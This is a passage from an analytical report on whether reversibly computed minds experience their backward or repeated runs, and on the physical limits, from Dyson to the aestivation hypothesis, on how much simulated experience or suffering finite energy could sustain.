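Some people at the workshop suggested a relative version of the condition, and Aaronson was happy to accept it. On this version, aliens running our universe as a simulation they could copy and rewind shouldn't regard us as conscious, but we should still regard each other as conscious. The total amount of suffering would then depend on the observer, so there would be no single total that a supply of energy could limit.

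His answers about such aliens are hard to reconcile. A commenter asked whether he would deserve no moral concern if aliens showed they could copy, predict and rewind him, and he said yes. But when he considered a similar case, in which aliens could enclose the Earth and make everything on it reversible without invading anyone's brain, he said his view would be wrong, since people take themselves to be conscious. The second answer seems better, because each person has stronger evidence of being conscious than anyone has for his proposed condition on consciousness.

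### Observers in a quantum computer

In 1985, the physicist David Deutsch described an experiment that would reverse a measurement made by an artificial intelligence running on a quantum computer. The AI measures a particle whose spin is in an equal superposition of up and down, which puts the computer into a superposition of the AI having seen "up" and the AI having seen "down". In both alternatives, the AI writes the same message, stating that it has seen one definite result without saying which. The experimenter keeps the message and reverses everything else.

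If quantum mechanics applies to the AI throughout, the particle returns to its original superposition, and a suitable measurement gives the same answer every time. If the AI's observation had made only one result real, that measurement would give two different answers equally often. The message doesn't prevent the reversal because it is the same in both alternatives and so contains no information about the result.

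Deutsch supports the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which both results occur. On that view, a successful reversal would undo the AI's experience but leave its message, which would be true. On Aaronson's view, a successful reversal would show that the AI had never been conscious, because anyone who could reverse it so completely would have too much control over it. Both sides expect the AI to write the message, so the message couldn't settle the disagreement.

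Howard Wiseman, Eric Cavalcanti and Eleanor Rieffel developed a stricter version in 2023 that uses two entangled particles, whose measurement results are correlated. An AI with human-level abilities measures one particle inside a quantum computer. An experimenter then either asks the AI what it saw or reverses its computation and measures the particle in another way. Meanwhile, a second experimenter far away measures the other particle.

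Suppose the AI has a definite thought about its result on every run, including those that the experimenter reverses, and that the experimenters' choices can't affect distant or earlier events. The correlations between the results must then stay within a certain limit, but quantum theory predicts that they will exceed it. If an experiment confirmed the prediction, physicists would have to give up at least one of the assumptions behind the limit. Someone who accepted Aaronson's condition could reject one of these, the assumption that a machine with human-level abilities has thoughts as real as a person's. The experiment would need a quantum computer large enough to run such an AI, far beyond anything that exists.

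A reversible emulation on classical hardware wouldn't raise this problem. Each of its bits has a definite value, and the surroundings constantly pick up traces of those values, so the emulation can't be in a superposition of different thoughts. The machine can run its program backward and clear its own history, but it can't remove those traces from its surroundings.

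## Whether running a mind backward adds experience

A reversible machine clears its history by running the program backward, so a mind simulated on it goes through nearly every stretch of thought at least twice, once in each direction. In the earlier example of a mind simulated for 1,000 seconds at a time, only the forward run counted as experience. Aaronson asks whether that is right. In his version, a quantum computer simulates a brain by applying an operation U, then clears the memory by applying the inverse, U⁻¹. Does the brain have the same thoughts a second time? Does running in reverse make the second experience different? Or is there no experience at all, since U followed by U⁻¹ leaves everything as it was?

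Under that last possibility, the backward run would feel like nothing and would also take away whatever the mind felt during the forward run.

### Corbin's argument from the symmetry of time

In *Reversible Computation and Experience*, a 2001 mailing list post, Corbin argued that a mind would have the same experience run backward as it would run forward. He started from the functionalist view that a Turing machine running the right program would be conscious, and from Bennett's proof that a machine can run any program reversibly. He argued that uncomputing is exactly what would happen if time ran the other way, and that no one could tell from any vantage point which way time is really going. Un-experiencing something fun would therefore be just as much fun as experiencing it, and by the same reasoning, un-experiencing torture would be just as bad as experiencing it.

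Some philosophers of time would support his premise. Farr (2021), in *Perceiving direction in directionless time*, defends the "C-theory", which holds that events have an order but no direction. For example, a book's publication lies between its writing and its reading, and describing the three from last to first is unusual but not false. Tim Maudlin, whom Farr quotes, objects that nothing would happen in a directionless world, so we would have no reason to suppose it contained minds. Farr considers this a stalemate because each side assumes what the other denies.

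Even if Corbin is right about time, his conclusion follows only if experience depends on nothing outside the machine. Reversing time would reverse the whole universe. The machine reverses only its own states while the clock on the wall still runs forward, so the backward run is a separate event. A functionalist could accept this assumption about experience for a mind in a closed simulated world.

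It is harder to see how the backward run could feel different, because at each moment the mind's working memory is identical to what it was at the corresponding moment of the forward run. Suppose the mind touches a hot stove, feels pain, pulls its hand away and feels relief. The machine then goes back through relief, pain and contact. The mind still remembers the burn during the relief, and when the machine gets back to the pain, the mind has no memory of the relief that the machine has just computed.

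Two accounts of felt time imply that a mind run backward would feel time moving forward as usual. According to QRI's *Pseudo-Time Arrow*, each moment of consciousness contains traces of the moments just before it, which give it a direction. Hemmo and Shenker (2019), in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics and the Psychological Arrow of Time*, argue that the feeling of direction must come from a physical asymmetry in the brain. They suggest that, ideally, someone who examined the brain's state at one moment could tell which direction was the past. If each state already contains the direction, running the states in reverse order would not change it. The experience would differ only if it depended on how one state changes into the next.

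Asking the mind would not reveal whether running it backward adds experience. In a reply to Corbin, Finney (2001) wondered what it would be like to have memories erased instead of stored, and pointed out that the mind would remember nothing of it. If an experimenter stopped the backward run halfway and ran the program forward again, the mind would carry on as though nothing had happened. Aaronson retells a story from the physicist John Preskill in which people ask a quantum computer whether it felt itself split into parallel copies while factoring a number. The computer replies that it might have known before, but now it can't remember.

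### Causes that come after their effects

Functionalism itself gives a reason to doubt that the backward run feels like anything. If a state is pain because of its causes and effects, their order should matter, and in the backward run the cry comes before the injury.

Suppose the mind sees a red light and thinks "stop". A green light would have led to "go". The backward run starts with the thought and works back to the light. If someone changed the thought to "go" at the start of the backward run, the machine wouldn't arrive at a green light. Its history records the steps that led to "stop", so undoing them from "go" would soon fill the working memory with nonsense. Similarly, Mlodinow and Brun's particles return to their uneven start only if nobody nudges them.

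In one respect, running a mind backward is more like playing a recording than like thinking. The history has no effect on the mind during the forward run, but during the backward run it determines which rule the machine undoes next and supplies everything the mind had forgotten.

Defenders of Corbin's conclusion could reply in two ways. They could deny that the machine has a built-in direction of cause and effect. The philosopher Huw Price, whom Farr cites, holds that this direction depends largely on the perspective of human agents. Defenders could also argue that what the mind feels depends only on the machine's actual states, which are the same in both runs, and not on how it would respond to a change that nobody makes. But accepting this second reply means giving up the usual functionalist reason for denying that a recording of a mind is conscious. Because that reason is hard to give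 up, the causal argument is the best reason so far for thinking that only the forward run involves experience.

### Untorture

*[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, the LessWrong discussion of Aaronson's talk, opens by asking whether torture happened if someone later "untortures" the victim by running the simulation backward, and what the untorture would feel like. One participant said that after a complete reversal, the universe looks as though the computation never happened. Another stressed that the victim would have no memory or trauma.

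Both remarks are about the state afterwards. A runner who completes a lap is back at the start, but has still run it. By the time the machine begins to run backward, the forward run is over, along with any pain it involved. If the power failed then, nobody would doubt that the victim had suffered, assuming simulated people can suffer at all. The cancelling view implies that if the power stayed on and the machine ran backward, the same forward run would have involved no suffering. Luke Somers made a similar point about Alice in her sealed room, and it seems decisive.

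Aaronson's own condition for consciousness doesn't support the idea that running a mind backward cancels its experience. On his view, a mind that someone could perfectly reverse was never conscious, so there is no experience to cancel.

Nothing about the machine suggests the weaker view, that the torture happened but the untorture compensates for it by being as pleasant as the torture was painful. The simulated brain goes through the same pain signals again, with no memory of having escaped them. If reversal turned pain into pleasure, it would presumably also turn pleasure into pain, so running a happy afternoon backward to clear the machine's memory would be a form of torture.

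A further question is whether a machine could run only the backward part. In the same mailing-list exchange, Fehlinger (2001) quoted a scene from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* in which a simulated man counts aloud for ten seconds while a computer calculates slices of that time in reverse order. Corbin replied that this was a different case because each slice still runs forward. If the man's states are A to E, Egan's computer runs D to E, then C to D, while a reversible machine goes from E to D to C. Yudkowsky (2001) objected that nobody could calculate the last slice without first calculating the ones before it.

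There might be exceptions if the simulated world obeys laws that work equally well in both directions of time. Someone could then take its final state, reverse the motion of every particle, and run the simulation from there, so that its history unfolds in reverse. But Finney (2005), in a later discussion called *The Time Deniers*, noted that specifying the final state seems to take far more information than specifying the starting state. The obvious way to get the final state is to run the simulation forward.

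In *A Simulacrum of Revenge*, Aguirre imagines a djinn who wants to make a simulated human suffer. The djinn has enough computing power to solve the equations for the human's quantum state once and then work out any moment directly. It begins to worry about whether the human would suffer only a tenth as much if it computed a tenth of the moments, and whether the suffering begins when it computes those moments or when it solves the equations. The story leaves both questions open, which is a reason not to assume that experience is proportional to the amount of calculation. However, a machine that works through a program step by step can run it backward only after running it forward at least once.

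### Whether a repeated experience counts again

Even if backward runs add no experience, a reversible machine that uses checkpoints to save memory must still repeat some forward runs. The total amount of experience then depends on whether an exact repetition adds any. Corbin was convinced that in almost all cases a repetition counts as much as the original. If he and a friend enjoyed the same party, but the machine running him had backtracked often, he would claim that the party had lasted longer for him, although he couldn't remember the extra time.

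Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, gives the fullest argument for counting repetitions. He asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences (Duplication) or share one (Unification). If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, and torturing someone would be no worse than doing nothing if an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed elsewhere. In an infinite universe, such a copy almost certainly exists, so under Unification nobody could cause any pain, which Bostrom finds absurd.

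His other argument is about evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang as 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers would get 3.1 kelvin by mistake. The measurement is still good evidence if mistaken readings are much rarer than correct ones. But on Unification, each possible experience exists exactly once, so readings of 3.1 would be as common as readings of 2.7, and the measurement would not be evidence of the actual temperature.

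Bostrom mostly discusses copies that exist at the same time, but his reasoning also applies to repetitions. He points out that under Unification, a brain might stop producing experience at 10:34 one night because the sequence of states it was entering had already occurred elsewhere, perhaps millions of years ago. It is just as odd to suppose that a machine's second run through an hour of agony would be painless because the first run had already produced the same experience.

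Arnold Zuboff was the only explicit defender of Unification that Bostrom found. Zuboff imagined surgeons swapping two identical brains piece by piece until each had taken the other's place, and argued that a person who never moved at any stage must have been in both places all along. Bostrom replied that this is a puzzle about who the person is, and that there are two streams of experience throughout. In a 2008 mailing-list discussion, Bruno Marchal dismissed Bostrom's ethical argument as wishful thinking. He thought ethics would still matter even if every experience occurred anyway, because some histories would be rarer than others.

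*the ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives another argument for ignoring copies, which is that the number of physical copies is not well defined and so can't matter. Bostrom illustrates the difficulty by imagining that every wire and gate of a computer is split lengthwise with insulation until there are two computers running the same mind. If the insulation leaks, there is no sharp point at which one mind becomes two. Bostrom concludes that experience can come in fractional amounts, so a partly divided computer might have 1.78 copies of an experience. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) lists this "slicing problem" among the challenges to digital consciousness.

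Repeated runs are easier to count than slices because the program determines when each one starts and stops, so the argument from vagueness is weaker here. Bostrom's arguments seem stronger than the replies, but the matter isn't settled. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether deleting one copy of an AI matters if millions remain. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that researchers can avoid deciding what counts as an individual by counting basic operations instead. But a count of operations would include every repetition, so using it to measure experience assumes that repetitions add experience.

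Bostrom also suggests that two halves of a computer support separate minds only if each could respond to different inputs on its own. A repeated forward run passes a similar test. If someone changed the checkpoint before the second run, the mind would think different but sensible thoughts, whatever had happened in the first run. A backward run fails this test, as the traffic light example showed.

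### Counting the runs

Bennett's recursive method, with 11 checkpoints, takes a mind through 1,024 segments of its life in 3^10 = 59,049 segment runs, or about 58 per segment. Every checkpoint the machine adds it later removes, except the last, so 29,525 of the runs go forward and 29,524 go backward. The table gives the total experience on each view, in segments. (All the figures in this part are new calculations. They assume that each segment is long enough to contain an experience.)

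| View | Total experience | Compared with a single forward run |
|---|---|---|
| Every run counts | 59,049 | 58 times as much |
| Only forward runs count, including repeats | 29,525 | 29 times as much |
| Repeats don't count, but running backward feels different | 2,047 | Twice as much |
| Repeats don't count, and running backward feels the same or like nothing | 1,024 | The same |
| Each backward run cancels a forward run | 1 | About a thousandth |

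If the mind is in pain, a schedule chosen only to save energy and memory could therefore multiply the suffering by 58 or leave it unchanged. A functionalist who accepts Duplication and ties experience to causes would conclude that the schedule multiplies it by 29. On the cancelling view, the mind would experience only the last segment, because the machine reverses all the others.

The repetitions are unevenly spread. The machine runs the first half of any stretch twice as often as the second half, so it goes through the first segment 1,024 times, the median segment 32 times, and the last segment once. If repetitions count, a painful minute at the start of the run would be about a thousand times worse than the same minute at the end, even though the mind would notice no difference.

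These counts treat each segment as a unit that the machine can run forward or backward. If the machine also has to keep and uncompute a history within the segment, each of the 59,049 segment runs would contain one forward pass and one backward pass. The total experience would then be 58 times that of a single run if only forward passes count, and 115 times if every pass counts.

More memory reduces the repetition. With 1,024 checkpoints, the machine needs only 2,047 runs, two for every segment except the last. Erasing old checkpoints also reduces it. In the earlier example with four checkpoints, erasing after every segment used about twice as much energy as the most efficient schedule, but it ran each segment once instead of 2.25 times on average. A designer who thought that repetitions added experience might use the extra energy to avoid them.

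Very short repetitions probably matter less. A Brownian computer backtracks at random, and Finney imagined a mind running on one that thinks a thought forward, then backward, then forward again. If the machine takes 11 steps forward for every 10 back, as Bennett's copying enzyme does under a weak push, it makes 21 moves for each step of progress. But the chance that it ever falls 100 steps behind a given point is (10/11)^100, or about one in 14,000. At 10^17 steps a second, a thought lasting a tenth of a second takes 10^16 steps, so the machine would essentially never reverse a whole thought.

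Finney later described a view on which this backtracking would still count, because moments that a computer executes more often carry more weight. On that view, people would even be more likely to be living inside a Brownian computer. Bostrom, however, argues that if an engineer doubled every gate in a computer but joined the outputs after each one, there would still be only one experience, because what a single gate does is too simple to produce one. The same reasoning suggests that repeating each step 21 times wouldn't produce 21 experiences, so a Brownian computer could save energy by backtracking without making a mind suffer more.

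## How much suffering a given supply of energy could sustain

A rule for counting repeated and backward runs determines how many mind-seconds a computation contains. The number of such computations that could run in the universe depends on energy, matter and time. Physicists have estimated this number in several ways, with results ranging from a large finite number to infinity.

### Endless thought on finite energy

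In *Time without end*, Dyson (1979) concluded that life could continue forever on a finite store of energy. He assumed a universe that keeps expanding and cooling, laws of physics that never change, and protons that never decay. His plan was for life to become colder and slower. The plan didn't use reversible logic, which Bennett had described six years earlier.

In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Krauss and Starkman put Dyson's plan into formulas before criticizing it. Dyson supposed that a creature copied into a form that runs at half the temperature would have the same experiences at half the speed. Each moment of experience would still produce the same entropy, about 10^23 k for a human, so the heat released per moment would be proportional to the temperature T. The number of moments per second would also be proportional to T, so the power the creature needs would be proportional to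 T².

The difficulty is getting rid of the heat. The most heat that a body's electrons can radiate falls as the cube of its temperature. The heat the creature needs to shed falls more slowly, so below some temperature it would overheat. Dyson's solution was for the creature to hibernate, thinking for a shrinking fraction of the time and continuing to radiate heat while it sleeps.

Suppose that T falls with time as t^-p and that the waking fraction falls in proportion to T. The creature then accumulates experience at a rate of t^-2p and uses energy at a rate of t^-3p. If p is 0.4, these rates are t^-0.8 and t^-1.2, so over all future time its total experience is unlimited but its total energy use is finite. The same is true for any p above 1/3 and up to 1/2. With p at 0.4, however, total experience grows only as t^0.2, so each doubling takes 31 times as long as all the time before it.

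Krauss and Starkman replied in 2000, after astronomers had found signs that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. If a cosmological constant (a fixed energy density of empty space) drives the acceleration, a horizon surrounds every observer and gives off faint radiation at a constant temperature of about 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin. A creature could stay colder than this only by running a refrigerator, which would use more energy than the lower temperature saved. Each moment of thought therefore requires some minimum amount of energy, and a finite supply can sustain only a finite number of moments. By Dyson's figures, a kilowatt-hour used at that temperature would still sustain about 10^36 moments, or 3 × 10^28 years of human experience (a new calculation).

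They also raised objections that apply even without a cosmological constant. The sleeper needs an alarm clock, which uses power and will eventually break while nobody is awake to repair it. In an emptying universe, a body also receives only a finite number of background photons over all future time, so it loses thermal contact with its surroundings. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson accepted that his plan fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, but argued that it could otherwise survive their criticism if life were analog instead of digital.

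### What a kilogram can do in a second

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd calculated the greatest speed and memory of a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. He used a version of the Margolus-Levitin limit with a constant four times as large as Earley's. If all the computer's energy, including the energy of its mass, went into computing, it could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second on about 2 × 10^31 bits. To hold that much memory, the computer would have to turn all its matter into radiation at nearly 600 million kelvin, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion.

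His figures for ordinary matter are more useful here. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and changed 10^15 times a second, the total would be 10^40 operations a second. Earlier examples assumed that a mind needs 10^15 operations a second and 10^15 bits. The kilogram would be fast enough for 10^25 such minds but would have enough memory for only 10 billion, each of which could run a quadrillion times faster than a human (a new calculation).

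Heat would keep a computer from running close to its maximum speed. Lloyd's litre-sized computer can radiate about 7 × 10^40 bits of error a second through its surface, so at full speed it could tolerate errors in fewer than one operation in 10 billion. Even at that error rate, it would need 4 × 10^26 watts, about the output of the Sun, and would use up its own mass-energy in less than a nanosecond. Lloyd takes this as a reason to run the computer more slowly.

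### From the stars to a colder sky

Lloyd's limits are rates, but *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives a total of at least 10^85 operations, enough for 10^58 emulated human lives. Bostrom imagines probes spreading at half the speed of light or faster and surrounding stars with solar collectors that power computers. Dividing the two totals gives 10^27 operations per life. If each life lasts a century, this is about 3 × 10^17 operations a second, 300 times Carlsmith's central figure, and the 10^58 lives add up to 3 × 10^67 mind-seconds (new calculations). Bostrom notes that reversible computing or waiting for the universe to cool could raise the estimate.

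Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, proposed that nobody has seen aliens because advanced civilizations may be aestivating, or sleeping through a warm season, until the universe is colder. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit, known as the Landauer limit, is proportional to temperature. The cosmic background will cool from about 3 kelvin to the horizon's 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin in about 1.4 trillion years, when a joule could erase 10^30 times as many bits as it can now. Sandberg and colleagues assume that even a reversible computer must erase bits to make new memory and correct errors.

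A civilization's waste heat keeps it warmer than the sky, so it can perform more erasures with the same energy by using it more slowly. Cutting the power to a ten-thousandth lowers the temperature to a tenth. The same energy is then enough for ten times as many erasures, but they happen at a thousandth of the rate. The table gives three plans for burning the ordinary matter of a supercluster of galaxies 50 million parsecs in radius.

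| Working temperature | Power | Time taken | Total erasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 × 10^-6 K | 5.7 × 10^21 watts | 10^33 years | 10^80 (as published) |
| 10^-8 K | 10^10 watts | 5.7 × 10^44 years | 10^93 |
| About 10^-30 K | About 10^-75 watts | 10^17 years per erasure | 10^115 |

The first total seems to be an error. The power, time and temperature in that row give about 2.5 × 10^90 erasures (calculated for this report). The other two plans work only if matter lasts far longer than 10^34 years. Sandberg and colleagues expect protons to decay no earlier than that, if they decay at all.

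### One bit now or one bit later

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that aliens have no need to wait for the universe to cool, because it is full of objects that are out of equilibrium and can absorb entropy now. The aestivation argument assumes that a computer must send its waste entropy into the cosmic background. The resource that matters is negentropy, the gap between a system's entropy and the most it could have with the same energy. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of information, whatever the temperature of the cosmic background.

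Take two stone blocks, one at 400 kelvin and one at 200, each of which needs 1,000 joules to warm by one degree (an example devised for this report). An ideal engine between them can power erasures until both reach 300 kelvin. No energy leaves the blocks, and their combined entropy rises by

1,000 × ln(300² / (400 × 200)) = 118 joules per kelvin,

which is equal to 1.2 × 10^25 bits. At 10^17 erasures a second, that would run a mind for about four years. The temperature of the sky doesn't appear in the calculation.

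Once the blocks are at the same temperature, the only usable temperature difference is between them and the sky, and waiting does help at this point. According to Bennett and colleagues' formula, the blocks could power another 2 × 10^28 erasures under a sky at 3 kelvin, or 2 × 10^30 if their owner waited until the sky cooled to 0.03 kelvin. Even at this stage, a civilization could build insulated containers, trap some of the background radiation in them and put entropy into it. Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting helps only after a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought it to a single temperature.

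Bennett and colleagues' reply removes the reason for staying idle today, but it doesn't lower the eventual total. Each erased bit uses up one bit of that total, whether it is erased early or late. 10^93 is therefore no less plausible as a ceiling than before, though Bennett and colleagues doubt that either side's simple model describes the far future well.

In his summary of *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom describes starlight falling on empty space as the loss of a common endowment, because a civilization could have used it to create beings with worthwhile lives. But if value comes from computation, and reversible computers need almost no negentropy, much less is being lost. Reversible computing does more than postpone the energy needed to erase changed bits, because the machine can uncompute most of them by running its steps backward. Suppose a vast simulated civilization runs for ages and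 produces a one-terabyte document. The machine can copy the document onto blank memory and uncompute everything else. Erasing the document later would take at least 2 × 10^-8 joules at 300 kelvin, however many people lived in the simulation.

The example is logically sound, but it leaves out friction and errors, and the machine has to clear its memory before it starts. Negentropy would still be useful, but the amount a civilization had would be a poor guide to how much experience it could create. That includes suffering, so a universe with little free energy left could still contain a great deal of it.

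### The bound rewritten

The original bound divided energy by the Landauer cost of the erasures in a mind-second. For a machine that uncomputes some of its garbage, the number of mind-seconds is at most

E / (n × kT ln 2 + r × ε).

Here n is the number of net erasures per mind-second, meaning bits the machine erases rather than uncomputes. These include corrected errors and unpredictable data from outside. The machine also performs r reversible operations per mind-second, each of which loses energy ε.

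The table applies the formula at 300 kelvin to the mind from earlier examples, which an ordinary computer runs with 10^17 erasures a second. The semi-reversible machine works in periods of 1,000 seconds. It makes 2 × 10^17 reversible steps per mind-second, each of which loses 1 percent of the Landauer cost. The error-limited machines make the same number of steps, but the only loss is from erasing the record of random faults. The last column uses the energy in Sandberg and colleagues' supercluster, 1.8 × 10^62 joules. (All the results are new calculations.)

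| Machine | Energy per mind-second | Experience from one kilowatt-hour | Mind-seconds from a supercluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional silicon, a million times the Landauer cost per bit | 290 joules | 3.5 hours | 6 × 10^59 |
| Landauer-limited | 2.9 × 10^-4 joules | 400 years | 6 × 10^65 |
| Semi-reversible | 5.7 × 10^-6 joules | 20,000 years | 3 × 10^67 |
| Limited by errors, one step in a million | 1.2 × 10^-8 joules | 9 million years | 1.5 × 10^70 |
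| Limited by errors, one step in a trillion | 2.4 × 10^-14 joules | 5 trillion years | 8 × 10^75 |

The limit is finite in every row. Reversible computing raises it by many orders of magnitude, but removes it only if n and ε can both fall to zero. The semi-reversible row already assumes logic far more efficient than anyone has measured, and the rows below it also assume negligible friction.

### What runs out when energy doesn't

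Running a machine more slowly reduces the energy it loses to friction at each step, but it reduces the mind-seconds the machine produces in a year by the same proportion. Cutting the energy lost per mind-second by a factor of a million this way therefore takes a million times as many machines to maintain the same output.

Suppose a machine runs a mind at human speed and loses energy equal to the Landauer limit at each step. If it ran a million times slower, it would use a millionth of the energy per second of experience, but the mind would experience only 32 seconds in a year. For friction to lose as little energy as errors do in the table's last row, the machine would have to run so slowly that one second of experience took 770 years. At that speed, a kilowatt-hour could sustain trillions of years of experience, but this would take more than 10^22 years (new calculations). The machine would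 wear out long before then, with almost all the energy unused.

More machines need more matter, mostly for memory. The semi-reversible machine keeps a history of 10^20 bits, which takes about 10 milligrams of matter at one bit per nucleus. A kilogram would therefore hold 100,000 such minds, compared with 10 billion if each stored only its own state. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a supercluster has enough solid matter for about 10^69 bits, or 10^49 minds with histories. If they all ran at human speed for 10^33 years, they would have a total of 3 × 10^89 mind-seconds of experience.

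The supercluster doesn't have enough energy for that. If minds ran at a fraction s of human speed, with the friction assumed above, the energy would be enough for 3 × 10^65 / s mind-seconds, and the time available would allow 3 × 10^89 × s. These limits are equal when s is about 10^-12, which gives 3 × 10^77 mind-seconds. That is half a trillion times the Landauer-limited total, but each mind would take 32,000 years to experience one second (new calculations).

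Errors would probably stop the machines from running so slowly. If one step in a trillion failed, the energy would run out after 8 × 10^75 mind-seconds. Stored bits also decay while the machine waits. Even if each bit lasted a trillion years on average, a history of 10^20 bits would pick up about 3 trillion errors in 32,000 years. Erasing those errors would use more than 10 million times as much energy as friction would (a new calculation). Bennett and colleagues point out that a constant error rate sets a best speed, and running any slower wastes negentropy. Sandberg and colleagues are more hopeful about memory, because a bit made from enough atoms would almost never flip by accident.

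The machine also has to radiate away the entropy from its errors, and the time this takes per erasure grows as 1/T³, so it is slower at lower temperatures. For the supercluster, it takes a tiny fraction of a second at 10^-8 kelvin and 10^17 years at 10^-30 kelvin. Distance also causes delays, since a signal takes 326 million years to cross the supercluster. This would matter for a single mind spread over the whole volume, but not for separate minds.

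### A finite memory can repeat itself

Krauss and Starkman also considered reversible computing, and accepted that under some assumptions it would allow infinitely many computations on finite energy. But they objected that a civilization can collect only a finite amount of matter, so it can store only a finite number of bits. To observe anything new or begin a new calculation, it eventually has to erase old data, which releases heat. Each release leaves the system in a lower energy state, and a finite system has a limited number of those. Without erasure, the civilization can only rearrange the same data, and they don't think it sensible to call that life.

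Whether a mind counts as alive makes no difference to whether it suffers. A memory of 10^15 bits has 2^(10^15) possible states, which limits how many different experiences a mind can have but not how often it can repeat them. In practice, the number is far too large to matter. The semi-reversible machine erases its old state every 1,000 seconds only because it has to free memory for something new. If it kept running the same 1,000 seconds of computation forward and backward, it would never need to erase anything except errors.

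A machine that repeated one hour of agony would need fewer erasures than one that gave a mind a long and varied life. Repeating the hour adds suffering only if repetitions count, as Bostrom's arguments suggest they do. In that case, finite memory would not limit total suffering, which would be limited only by friction, errors and the lifetime of the hardware.

### A ceiling is not a forecast

People who study suffering risks, the danger of suffering on an astronomical scale, have a reason to care about these limits. In *The future of growth*, Magnus Vinding, who writes about reducing suffering, cites Lloyd's calculation that computers would reach the ultimate limits within about 250 years if their power kept doubling every two years. Vinding uses this to argue that growth must slow down. Lloyd thought it highly unlikely that the doubling would continue for that long.

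A limit on the growth of computing would do little to limit suffering, because Lloyd's ultimate computer is some 40 orders of magnitude faster than the machines he compared it with. The estimated totals are also too high to be reassuring. They cover what the resources could support if someone gathered them, built the machines and ran minds on them for as long as possible. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* gives an extreme figure, an upper bound on all the computation that matter can have performed since the universe began, whether or not anyone existed to feel anything.

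Forecasting the amount of suffering would also require knowing how much of the capacity will be used for minds, what share of those minds will suffer, and how badly. None of these can be derived from physics. Bostrom's figure of 10^58 lives is usually quoted as a measure of how much good the future could contain, but the same computers could run 10^58 miserable lives on the same energy. If one life in 10^20 were miserable, there would be 10^38 miserable lives. That share is invented, so the result is not evidence that any such lives will exist.

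Sandberg and colleagues briefly consider a civilization that cares only about reducing suffering and meets another that plans to create a great deal of it. The first would have a reason to destroy as much of the second's resources as possible, even if doing so ended all future computation. If the second civilization used Landauer-limited computers, destroying half its energy would prevent half the suffering. But if it used slow reversible machines and had plenty of energy to spare, the same attack might prevent almost none, and the attacker would have to destroy the memory and processors instead.
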